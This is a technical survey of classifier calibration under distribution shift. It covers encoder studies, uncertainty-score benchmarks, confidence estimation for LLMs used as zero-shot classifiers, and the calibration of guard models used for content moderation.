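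### Inputs, class balance and label meaning

The inputs can change while the right label for any given text stays the same. A classifier that knew the true probability for every possible text would remain calibrated under such a change, but real classifiers are at best calibrated on average. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.8 to a group of sentences, half of them short and half long. It gets 90% of the short ones and 70% of the long ones right, so it is calibrated, with an average accuracy of 80%. In a new source where 80% of the sentences given this confidence are long, it gets only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74% right. Accuracy falls here even though all the sentences resemble the training data. Unfamiliar sentences add a further problem, because the softmax can still assign them high confidence.

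The class balance can also change. Suppose half of the sentences in one collection are complex, and that a calibrated classifier gives a sentence a probability of 0.8 of being complex. The odds are 4 to 1. In another collection, only 10% of the sentences are complex, but complex sentences look the same as before, and so do simple ones. The odds then have to shrink by the same factor as the odds of the class itself:

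new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)],

where π is the old share of complex sentences and π′ the new one. Here the new odds are 4 × (1/9) / 1 = 0.44, which is a probability of 0.31. The classifier still gives 0.8, so it calls the sentence complex when "simple" is more than twice as likely.

Average figures can hide this. Suppose the classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and labels 80% of complex sentences and 80% of simple sentences correctly. Among 1,000 sentences from the new collection, 100 of them complex, it calls 260 complex and is right about 80 of those (31%), and it calls 740 simple and is right about 720 (97%). Its overall accuracy is still 80%, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero. The classwise ECE, which is computed separately for each label's probability, is 0.26. Someone who knows that complex sentences are rare in the new collection could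 easily find most of the errors, since 180 of the 200 are among the 260 "complex" answers, but the classifier's confidence is the same for every answer.

Finally, the meaning of the labels can change. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) combines ten emotion datasets that share the labels joy, sadness, anger and fear. Joy includes love and gratitude in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, but love is a separate label in EMit, a collection of Italian tweets. A classifier trained on GoEmotions can be calibrated for that dataset's definition of joy and still be wrong about what other annotators call joy. Unlabelled text from the new source would not reveal this mismatch, however much of it was available.

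These changes often happen together. Over time, new products bring new words, a wave of complaints changes the class balance, and a revised moderation rule changes what counts as hateful. The studies below vary the source or language of the text, and none isolates the effect of time.

### Two findings from 2020 that seem to conflict

Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar text. For comparison, they also trained two smaller models without pre-training, Decomposable Attention and ESIM. The tasks were natural language inference (trained on SNLI, with the more varied MNLI as the unfamiliar text), recognizing paraphrases (from Quora questions to tweets) and choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence (from SWAG to HellaSWAG, which is designed to be difficult for pre-trained models). The table gives the ECE in percentage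 points.

| Test data | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| MNLI (unfamiliar) | 8.8 | 12.8 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Quora (familiar) | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Twitter (unfamiliar) | 9.8 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| HellaSWAG (unfamiliar) | 40.4 | 19.6 | 12.6 | 11.9 |

Every model was worse calibrated on unfamiliar text. The pre-trained models had a clear advantage on MNLI and HellaSWAG but none on tweets.

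The same results show that BERT is less confident on unfamiliar text. Its accuracy was 79.4% on SWAG and 34.5% on HellaSWAG. The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so its average confidence must have been at least 76.9% on SWAG and at most 47.1% on HellaSWAG. Confidence therefore fell by at least 29.8 points, while accuracy fell by 44.9.

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) reported in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* that fine-tuned BERT was severely miscalibrated. When sorting newsgroup posts into 15 topics, BERT was more accurate than a small convolutional network (87.4% compared with 83.9%), but its ECE was higher (9.5 points compared with 4.0). On text from the same source as the training data, BERT's ECE ranged from 6.7 to 11.6 points across six datasets of posts, questions and scientific articles.

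Kong and colleagues blame the size of the model, but both studies used the version of BERT with about 110 million parameters, so size cannot explain why they disagree. The training data are a more plausible explanation. Kong and colleagues had between 7,000 and 23,000 training texts for 8 to 134 labels, which left fewer than 170 texts per label when there were 134 labels. Desai and Durrett's smallest training set, SWAG, has about 73,500 examples, each with four possible answers. A network can fit a small training set within a few epochs, after which further training mainly raises its confidence, as Khan and Misri's longer runs suggested. Neither 2020 study varied the amount of training data to test this.

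The papers also make different comparisons. Desai and Durrett asked whether BERT was better calibrated than older models. Its ECE of 7.0 to 12.6 points on unfamiliar text could be lower than the older models' and still be poor. Kong and colleagues found about the same ECE on familiar text. The simplest model in the table was better calibrated than BERT on SNLI, and the convolutional network was better calibrated than BERT on newsgroup posts.

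"Out of distribution" also means something different in each paper. Desai and Durrett use it for new text with the same labels, so a prediction can still be right. Kong and colleagues use it for text that fits none of the labels, such as posts from five newsgroups left out of training. Every answer is then wrong, so a classifier with 15 labels should ideally give each one a probability of 1/15. BERT often gave one label a high probability instead. It was especially poor at detecting posts from the five missing newsgroups and did better with sentences from film reviews, which are very different from newsgroup posts.

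### More encoders and less data

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, extended the comparison to five encoders: BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They trained each one six times per task and tested how it handled a shift from film reviews to restaurant reviews in sentiment classification, from MNLI to SNLI in inference, and from SWAG to HellaSWAG. ECE rose for all five on the unfamiliar text, most of all for XLNet, while ELECTRA's was the lowest or close to it throughout. Larger versions were usually slightly worse calibrated than standard ones on familiar text but better on unfamiliar text. On unfamiliar text, the models that made more errors also tended to be worse calibrated.

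Xiao and colleagues also measured error ranking, using the share of all pairs of predictions in which a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one. Ignoring ties, this share equals (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. With an AUROC of 0.80, the share is 0.0095 at 95% accuracy and 0.032 at 80%. The measure can therefore more than triple under shift even when the ranking is no worse, because there are more errors to pair with right answers.

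In *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) asked what happens when training data are scarce. On English, Danish and Finnish text, they compared BERT models with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. They ranked the predictions by uncertainty and by loss, which is high for confident mistakes, and measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1.

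In a task that involved finding names in Danish text, the best BERT variant's τ per word fell from 0.56 on news to 0.25 on tweets, while a plain LSTM's fell only from 0.50 to 0.47. The models with the least training data had the highest correlations on the tweets, so more data seemed to make the uncertainty less informative. Ulmer and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning makes a pre-trained model forget features that would have marked a text as unusual.

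The evidence for this is thin. The Danish test has only 109 tweets. On the Finnish part-of-speech task, the best BERT variant still had the highest τ on unfamiliar text, at 0.26 compared with 0.21 for the best LSTM. The English task, recognizing what users want from a voice assistant, is the only one that classifies whole texts. Its unfamiliar requests have no correct label, so the researchers could not compare uncertainty with loss on them.

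An uncertainty score can recognize unfamiliar text and still be poor at finding the errors in it. In the Danish results, the uncertainty of three BERT variants distinguished tweets from news quite well, with an AUROC of 0.86, whereas the LSTMs achieved 0.50 to 0.65. But within the tweets, BERT's uncertainty was less informative about which words it had got wrong.

### Newer tests on emotions, mental health and reviews

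Results from 2026 mostly confirm that calibration gets worse on text from a new source. Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, on one emotion dataset at a time, and tested each version on every dataset that allowed a fair test. The texts are posts, tweets and comments in five languages.

| Encoder | Test data | ECE | Brier score (all labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
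| tabularisai | Same dataset | 0.129 | 0.305 |
| tabularisai | Other datasets | 0.226 | 0.527 |
| XLM-EMO | Same dataset | 0.134 | 0.308 |
| XLM-EMO | Other datasets | 0.195 | 0.443 |

Macro-F1 fell by 16.3 points for tabularisai and by 9.5 for XLM-EMO. Calibration also worsened more for tabularisai, as Xiao and colleagues would have predicted from its larger loss of accuracy. Both encoders were already overconfident on familiar data.

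Language mattered less than the dataset. Training XLM-EMO on data in the same language as the test set made no difference to its macro-F1. For tabularisai, same-language training raised macro-F1 by 4.2 points on average, but the gain varied so much between datasets that it may not hold for new ones. The best training set was often from the same collection as the test set but in another language, such as French Facebook posts for a test on German ones. This suggests that the choice of texts and the annotation rules matter more than language. Piccolo and colleagues did not measure whether wrong predictions still tended to have lower confidence than correct ones.

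Shift can also turn an underconfident classifier into an overconfident one. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) averaged the probabilities of three encoders that sort Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. On about 22,000 test posts from the same collection, the ensemble was slightly underconfident, with an ECE of 0.006. On 916 posts from another Reddit collection, which covers only depression and suicidal ideation, it was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.066.

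The tenfold increase overstates the change, because the second test set is much smaller. A calibrated classifier with a similar accuracy would have an ECE of roughly 0.03 on 916 posts by chance. The overconfidence is more certain, since it also appeared in each of the single models. A change in class balance may have contributed as well as the new text, since 85% of the original test posts were in the suicidal ideation class.

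Text from a different source can also be easier for a classifier. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) took a RoBERTa sentiment classifier trained on tweets and ran it on 5,000 Yelp reviews, then on paraphrases of those reviews by two small language models.

| Text | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 82.2% | 0.056 |
| Paraphrased by Qwen3.5-4B | 88.0% | 0.045 |
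| Paraphrased by Gemma4-E4B | 86.0% | 0.029 |

Shroff suggests that the paraphrases remove quirks of individual reviewers and leave shorter, more typical expressions of sentiment. The instruction to keep the exact sentiment may also have helped, by leading the language models to make it more explicit. Either way, a classifier that looks well calibrated on paraphrased or machine-written text may be less well calibrated on text written by people.

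Confidence remained useful on the original reviews, even though they were not tweets. Shroff had the classifier abstain whenever its confidence was below 0.6, which removed 14% of the reviews and raised accuracy on the rest to 88.9%. Only 41.3% of the removed predictions were right, fewer than random guessing between positive and negative would get. This is probably because the classifier has a third label, "neutral", which is always wrong on these reviews. If so, part of the gain comes from a mismatch between label sets that a developer could have fixed directly. Shroff also chose the threshold using the test reviews, so the gain may be smaller on other data.

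The classifier was only slightly less confident on sarcastic tweets, averaging 0.741 compared with 0.770 on others. The difference is statistically significant because there were 3,468 tweets, but the test statistic implies that a random sarcastic tweet gets lower confidence than a random sincere one only 55% of the time. The tweets have no sentiment labels, so it is unknown whether the classifier was less confident when it was wrong.

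Typing errors are another kind of shift. *UAT-LITE* improved calibration on clean text but not on text with altered characters.

### A benchmark of ten uncertainty scores

The studies so far provide little evidence on whether uncertainty scores still identify errors when the text comes from somewhere else, or on which score does so best. The most detailed evidence is in Khallaf and Sharoff's *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, which compares ten scores for a classifier of simple and complex text: softmax response and entropy, four dropout scores, the Mahalanobis distance, HUQ, Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest.

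Khallaf and Sharoff trained and tested their classifiers on ReadMe++, a collection of roughly 6,200 graded texts in five languages, using five-fold cross-validation. They then applied the classifiers to sentences from Wikipedia and Vikidia, and to Simplext, a set of 334 Spanish news texts, half of them simplified by hand. The training data included English and French but not Catalan, Italian or Spanish.

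| Test data | Average F1 of the two classes |
|---|---|
| ReadMe++, English | 0.86 |
| ReadMe++, French | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia/Vikidia, English | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia/Vikidia, French | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia/Vikidia, Spanish | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia/Vikidia, Italian | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia/Vikidia, Catalan | 0.63 |
| Simplext, Spanish | 0.67 |

As with emotions, a new source hurt the classifier more than a new language did. It did slightly better on Spanish encyclopedia sentences than on French ones, although its training data included French.

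The encyclopedia test changes the inputs, the class balance and the meaning of the labels at once. A third of the training texts are complex, compared with about half of the encyclopedia sentences. By the odds formula, a sentence with a 0.40 probability of being complex in the training data should have a 0.57 probability in the new data, so a classifier calibrated on the training data would call too many sentences simple.

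The encyclopedia data is also labeled differently, by each sentence's source instead of its reading level. The training data and the familiar test data both leave out ReadMe++ texts at level B2, which falls between simple and complex, but sentences of that difficulty can still appear in the Wikipedia data.

The English results allow a rough estimate of how much the class balance explains. On familiar text, 93% of the classifier's "simple" answers and 80% of its "complex" answers were right. If it had recognized each class as well as before, the new balance alone would have changed these figures to 83% and 91%. The actual figures were 68% and 79%, so most of the loss must come from unfamiliar sentences or from the different labelling rule. Plain Wikipedia sentences would produce this kind of error, since the classifier labels them "simple" but the dataset labels them "complex".

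### Does abstaining still help?

Abstaining on the 10% most uncertain predictions raised macro-F1 on familiar text by an average of 3.4 points with the best uncertainty scores. The gains were smaller on the encyclopedia sentences and depended much more on which score was used. The change in macro-F1 ranged from −1.0 points in Catalan to 1.7 in Spanish with softmax response, and from 1.6 in Catalan to 2.9 in English with the averaged dropout probability.

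The next table gives the change in macro-F1, in points, when the classifier abstains on 15%.

| Score | Catalan | English | French | Spanish | Simplext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | −0.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| Averaged dropout probability | 2.6 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Dropout variance | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 | −3.1 |
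| HUQ | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 | −2.3 |
| Local Outlier Factor | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | −2.8 |
| Isolation Forest | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 | −0.3 |

In English, softmax response and the averaged dropout probability did about equally well on familiar text, with gains of 4.3 and 4.4 points. On the encyclopedia sentences, the gain from softmax response fell to 2.6 points, while the gain from dropout stayed about the same.

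The gains alone make the scores look better than they are, because a classifier that makes more errors can gain more from abstaining. It helps to compare the error rate among the rejected predictions with the overall rate. On familiar English text, the error rate among the 5% least confident predictions was four times the overall rate. On the encyclopedia sentences, 36% of the least confident predictions were wrong, compared with 27% of all predictions. With the averaged dropout probability, 54% of the rejected predictions were wrong, twice the overall rate.

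In Catalan, softmax response did worse than chance at this level. Only 32% of the rejected predictions were wrong, compared with about 37% of all predictions. The labelling rule may partly explain this. If the classifier is confident that plain Wikipedia sentences are simple but they are labelled otherwise, many of its errors will be confident ones. An uncertainty score computed from the text can't be expected to find these errors, and they may not be errors by the training data's definition of "simple".

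### Is dropout the most robust choice?

Khallaf and Sharoff conclude that dropout-based scores work consistently well across languages and are more robust to shift. Their tables partly support this. On familiar text, dropout had no general advantage. Abstaining on 5% of predictions in Arabic, English, French and Russian raised macro-F1 by an average of 1.8 points with either softmax response or the averaged dropout probability, and by 1.6 points with the Mahalanobis distance.

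By error-detection AUROC, dropout was among the weaker choices.

| Score | Arabic | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Averaged dropout probability | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Most of these differences could be due to chance, because the values for a single score typically had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.14 across the five parts of the data. Elsewhere in the paper, Khallaf and Sharoff call the Mahalanobis distance the most reliable choice overall, which fits the results on familiar text but not on new text.

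Under shift, the probability averaged across dropout passes did better than softmax response on all five test sets. The difference is small in Spanish and clearest in Catalan, English and French, where it exceeds the typical variation between the five classifiers. Variance and mutual information, which measure only the disagreement between passes, were less dependable. Abstaining on 5% of cases with either measure slightly lowered macro-F1 in Catalan. Entropy of the averaged probabilities gave nearly the same results as the averaged probability, as expected with two labels.

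We can conclude little from the Simplext results, because rejecting 5% of the texts means rejecting only 17, and the gain from rejecting 15% varied by about 6 points between classifiers for both softmax response and the averaged dropout probability.

Dropout may have an advantage because a single pass can be confident about an unfamiliar sentence even when that confidence would fall if some units were dropped, though Khallaf and Sharoff did not test this explanation. If the probability of "simple" is 0.95 with all units active but 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 in three passes with dropout, the average is 0.75, and the sentence ranks as more uncertain. A familiar sentence with the same initial confidence might stay near 0.95 in every pass. Keeping the average, and not just the spread, also preserves information about which sentences are close to the decision boundary.

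They also describe dropout as better calibrated under adverse conditions, but for the encyclopedia and news texts they report only the gains from abstaining, not ECE or AUROC.

### Reading the calibration figures

Khallaf and Sharoff measured calibration on familiar text using a "confidence" derived from each uncertainty score, not the classifier's own probabilities. They rescaled the score to lie between 0 and 1 and subtracted it from 1. The ECE therefore depends on the rescaling, as it does for any score that isn't a probability, so these results need careful interpretation.

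HUQ has an ECE of 0.39 in English, the worst of the ten scores, although its AUROC of 0.73 is among the best. HUQ is built from ranks, which average 0.5 if they are evenly spread, and the classifier was right on 89% of the English texts. The signed gap between average confidence and accuracy should therefore be 0.50 − 0.89 = −0.39, which matches the reported value. The same calculation also matches the reported values for Arabic (−0.33) and French (−0.38). The high ECE comes from the use of ranks and is not evidence that HUQ is bad at finding errors.

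The low ECE of mutual information, 0.08 in English, is no more meaningful. The passes agree on most texts, so the rescaled confidence is almost always close to 1, and its average of 0.95 happens to be near the accuracy. Giving every text a confidence of 0.95 would lower the ECE to about 0.06.

Even the figures for softmax response may be misleading. Its signed gap of −0.08 in English may reflect rescaling rather than underconfidence. Softmax response measures uncertainty as one minus the highest class probability, so with two labels it cannot exceed 0.5. If the rescaling stretched this range to run from 0 to 1, it doubled every uncertainty score, and a confidence of 0.90 (an uncertainty of 0.10) became 0.80. Undoing this would give an average confidence of about 0.91 in English, slightly above the accuracy. The same correction would make the Arabic classifier, which has a reported gap of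 zero, overconfident by about 8 points.

The paper describes a calibration slope below 1 as a sign of underconfidence in one table and of overconfidence in another. The second reading is closer to standard usage. Nearly all the reported slopes are well below 1, so the choice of reading determines whether each method is judged underconfident or overconfident. The slopes come from a straight line fitted to right and wrong answers, so they should not be compared with the logistic slopes common in medicine.

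The areas under the risk–coverage curve, mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, are probably average accuracies, as the English result for softmax response suggested. HUQ's French results support this reading, because an area of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.88 give a normalised area of 0.63, which matches the reported value.

Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor don't fit this pattern. In English, Isolation Forest has an area of 0.81, below the overall accuracy of 0.89, which would mean its ranking is worse than random. But its AUROC is 0.73, which is better than random. The most likely explanation is that the calculation sorted these two scores in the wrong direction. Because the paper treats low areas as good, it marks Isolation Forest as best on this measure.

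When Khallaf and Sharoff reject the 1% most uncertain predictions, their tables show that 58% of the rejected predictions were wrong. They write that this captures 58% of the errors, but about 18% of all predictions were wrong, so rejecting 1% can remove at most one error in 18. In Arabic, 67% of the rejected predictions were wrong, or two out of three rejected texts in each part of the data.

### How far the measures agree

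Khallaf and Sharoff also examined whether different measures would lead to the same choice of score. For each language, they computed Kendall's τ between pairs of measures, using the results of all ten scores on all five parts of the data. A τ of 0.75 means two measures agree on the order of about seven out of eight pairs of results, and a τ of zero means they agree on half.

| Measure compared with AUROC | Arabic | English | French | Hindi | Russian |
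|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| AUPRC | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Normalised risk–coverage area | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 after rejecting 5% | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

AUROC and the normalised risk–coverage area agree strongly, as expected, because both measure error ranking and remove most of the effect of accuracy. With 50 results per language, a τ between −0.2 and 0.2 is hard to distinguish from zero, so the ECE shows no reliable relation to AUROC. This fits the principle that calibration and error ranking are separate properties. However, the ECE here mostly reflects how each score was rescaled, so these correlations cannot show whether a classifier with better-calibrated probabilities also ranks its errors better.

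In English, the ten scores led to macro-F1 values between 0.85 and 0.88 after rejecting 5%, but the values for a single score varied by about 0.02 between parts of the data. Much of the macro-F1 ranking therefore depends on which part was easier to classify rather than which score was better, which explains its weak link to AUROC. It would be fairer to compare the scores by how much they improve macro-F1 over the same classifier without abstention.

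A high AUROC on familiar text also did not reliably predict better results on new text. In English, HUQ and Isolation Forest had the highest AUROC on ReadMe++, at 0.73, while the averaged dropout probability had 0.65. When the classifiers abstained on 15% of the English encyclopedia sentences, macro-F1 rose by 4.6 points with the averaged dropout probability and by 1.9 with HUQ, but fell by 0.5 with Isolation Forest.

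## Large generative models used as classifiers

The classifiers in the previous sections have a final layer that produces one number per label. A generative language model writes text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. A developer can turn it into a classifier without any training examples by listing the labels in a prompt. The model then answers in text, and the developer can assign a confidence to that answer in several ways.

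### Probabilities of the label words

The closest equivalent to softmax confidence uses the probabilities of the label words. Suppose the prompt asks whether the sentence about ratification is simple or complex, and the model gives "complex" a probability of 0.12 as the next token and "simple" 0.03. The other 0.85 goes to tokens such as "The", which could begin a longer answer. The usual method ignores these tokens and rescales the rest:

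P(complex) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.03) = 0.80.

Probabilities of 0.76 and 0.19 would give the same result, so the rescaling hides how much probability the model gave to other words. Some of those words may be synonyms of the labels. If the model also gives "difficult" 0.05 and "easy" 0.10, adding these to the matching labels gives 0.17 for "complex" and 0.13 for "simple", and the rescaled confidence in "complex" drops from 0.80 to 0.57. *The Silent Vote* (2026) identifies this rescaling, or renormalisation, as a significant cause of overconfidence.

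Developers often replace the labels with letters, so that each answer is a single token. But models can be biased towards some letters regardless of the text. Suppose a model's logit for "complex" exceeds its logit for "simple" by 0.5 before a letter bias adds 1 to the logit of whichever label is option A. The probability of "complex" is then 0.82 if it is option A but 0.38 if it is option B, so swapping the options changes the answer. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) randomises which label is A for each article, so that this bias doesn't dominate the calibration measurement. The bias still affects each individual confidence. Running the model with both orders and averaging the logits would remove it in this example and give 0.62, but this requires a second pass.

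Another problem is that the prediction can depend on how we combine the token probabilities of labels with several tokens. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to "negative" and 0.40 to "very" as the first token, and 0.50 to "negative" after "very". Multiplying gives "very negative" a score of 0.20, so the prediction is "negative". Because multiplication lowers the scores of longer labels, some researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. That gives "very negative" about 0.45, so it becomes the prediction.

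### Other sources of confidence

A developer with training data can replace the model's output layer with a classification head, which produces one logit per label. The scores for encoders then apply unchanged. Three other methods need no training:

- **Sampling:** run the prompt several times with some randomness and use the share of runs that give the most common answer.
- **P(True):** show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of "True".
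- **Stated confidence:** ask the model to give a number or a phrase such as "very confident".

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that token probabilities and stated confidence are not interchangeable, since a model can have one well calibrated and the other badly calibrated.

*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares the methods on eleven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, without fine-tuning. The five datasets cover customer requests, newsgroup topics, sentiment and fact-checking, and have 3 to 151 labels each. The table gives averages over nine of the models, excluding the two small Llama 3.2 models. AUROC here means error-detection AUROC.

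| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label words, probabilities multiplied | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Label words, adjusted for length* | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 |
| Letters instead of labels | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 |
| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Stated percentage, after the answer | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated five-point scale, after the answer | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |

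*Counting only the tokens at which the labels differ.

Label-word probabilities ranked errors much better than stated confidence or sampling did, but they were badly calibrated. Their ECE was 0.223, not much better than the 0.277 that would result from giving every answer a confidence of 100%. Using letters instead of label words lowered accuracy by about six points but hardly affected the ranking.

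Sampling probably did badly because Cook and Song used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the ratio between label probabilities. Probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 become 0.94 and 0.06, and ten samples then all agree 55% of the time. Many answers therefore tie at 100% confidence, and the score cannot rank them.

The five-point scale had the lowest average ECE, but this may be weak evidence that the models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The scale converts "very confident" to 80%, so a model that always gives this reply will have a low ECE wherever its accuracy is near 80%, like classifier A in the first section. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) do state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

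A model's stated confidence may be unreliable even when the model contains the information needed to estimate its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one that carries stated confidence.

Earlier studies have reached different conclusions about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers are identical.

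Averages also hide large differences between models. With length-adjusted label words, Qwen 3.5 9B had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.793. Gemma 4 31B was more accurate (0.80 compared with 0.75), but its ECE was 0.190 with a similar method. Cook and Song chose these combinations after seeing the test results, so the combinations may do less well on new data. They also used only one prompt per method and dataset, so the results don't show how much prompt wording matters.

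### Instruction tuning and label smoothing

Developers usually turn a pre-trained language model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example requests and responses. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) compared open models with and without this step on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The reliability diagrams show that the tuned versions were more overconfident, although their developers had tuned them on different data.

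Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse. They rely on an earlier theorem that links less diverse features to a weaker guarantee on calibration error for unfamiliar data. The theorem makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it, because a weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a larger error.

They then tuned three models themselves, with and without label smoothing. In ordinary training, the target probability for the next token in the example response is 1. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target is about 0.9, and the rest is spread evenly over the vocabulary. The table gives the ECE on MMLU in percentage points, without and with smoothing.

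| Model | Tuned on Alpaca | Tuned on Tulu3 | Tuned on OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.4 → 9.4 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 7.1 → 1.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 11.3 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 3.8 → 1.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | 34.3 → 12.5 | 34.1 → 2.0 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all nine cases and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. But when Huang and colleagues compared LLaMA3 models, smoothing helped much less at 3 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and even less at 1 billion.

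Their explanation is that shorter vectors inside the model limit how large the logits can get, while a larger vocabulary spreads the probability over more tokens. A small model with a large vocabulary therefore cannot easily concentrate its probability on one token. Smoothing only counteracts overconfidence, so it has little to correct in such a model.

Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this account well, because it improved the most despite being small and having a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a cap on its logits, which they say lets small models become overconfident. One would expect a cap to reduce overconfidence instead.

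All these tests used multiple-choice questions, where errors often come from missing knowledge. Cook and Song point out that uncertainty in text classification more often comes from ambiguity, so the effect may be larger or smaller there.

### Moderation classifiers

Many chatbots use a second language model, called a guard model, to label users' messages and the chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. Distribution shift is hard to avoid here because people keep finding new ways to phrase harmful requests, and developers keep replacing the chatbots whose replies the guard model labels.

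In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models from 2023 and 2024 on 12 public datasets. They computed confidence by normalising the probabilities of the two label words. The average ECE ranged from 14.4 to 28.5 points for users' messages and from 11.4 to 28.0 for replies. For several models, most predictions had confidence above 90%.

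The same guard's calibration varied widely between datasets. Llama-Guard's ECE was 9.0 points on one set of messages and 68.1 on a set of harmful requests, many of which it must have confidently misjudged.

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on messages that people or programs had altered to get past a chatbot's safeguards. ECE was generally higher for these messages than for the replies to them. WildGuard, the most accurate guard on the messages, had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9 points. An F1 of 92.8% implies an error rate of at most about 13%, and overconfident predictions can't add more than the error rate to the ECE. More than 21 points of the ECE must therefore come from underconfident predictions, unless the two figures were calculated inconsistently.

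WildGuard's ECE also varied with the chatbot that wrote the replies, from 9.2 to 37.3 points across ten chatbots. Some of this variation is due to chance, because each chatbot supplied only part of the test set.

Contextual calibration uses a message containing only a space to measure a guard's tendency to favour one label. It divides each label's probability by its probability for this blank message and then rescales. The blank message's probability of "safe" was 29% for one guard and 99.5% for WildGuard. The correction lowered the average ECE on messages for five of six guards, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4 to 24.1 points. This is probably because WildGuard gives the blank message odds of 199 to 1 in favour of "safe", so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. A message with a 1% probability of being unsafe then gets 67%. A blank message is harmless, so much of the tendency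 that the method removes may be correct.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested their own LLaDA-Guard and 12 existing guards, including newer ones, on seven datasets that they had not used to train LLaDA-Guard. Their model estimates how probable the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, and derives its confidence from the ratio. The table shows six of the 13 models.

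| Guard model | Average ECE (points) | Lowest and highest ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 1.9 to 16.0 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 2.5 to 26.6 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 2.1 to 23.8 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 3.4 to 27.1 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 3.2 to 26.9 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8 | 3.3 to 65.4 | 0.63 |

Llama Guard 4 was no better calibrated than its predecessor, and its log loss was worse than the 0.69 a model would get by always predicting a probability of 0.5. It must have made some extremely confident mistakes, which the ECE barely reflects.

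The lower averages in this table don't show that guards have improved since 2024, because Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which appear in both studies, also look better here. On ToxicChat, which both studies used, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 14.5 points in the first study and 7.7 in the second. Details of the evaluation evidently affect measured ECE as much as the differences between many of the guards do.

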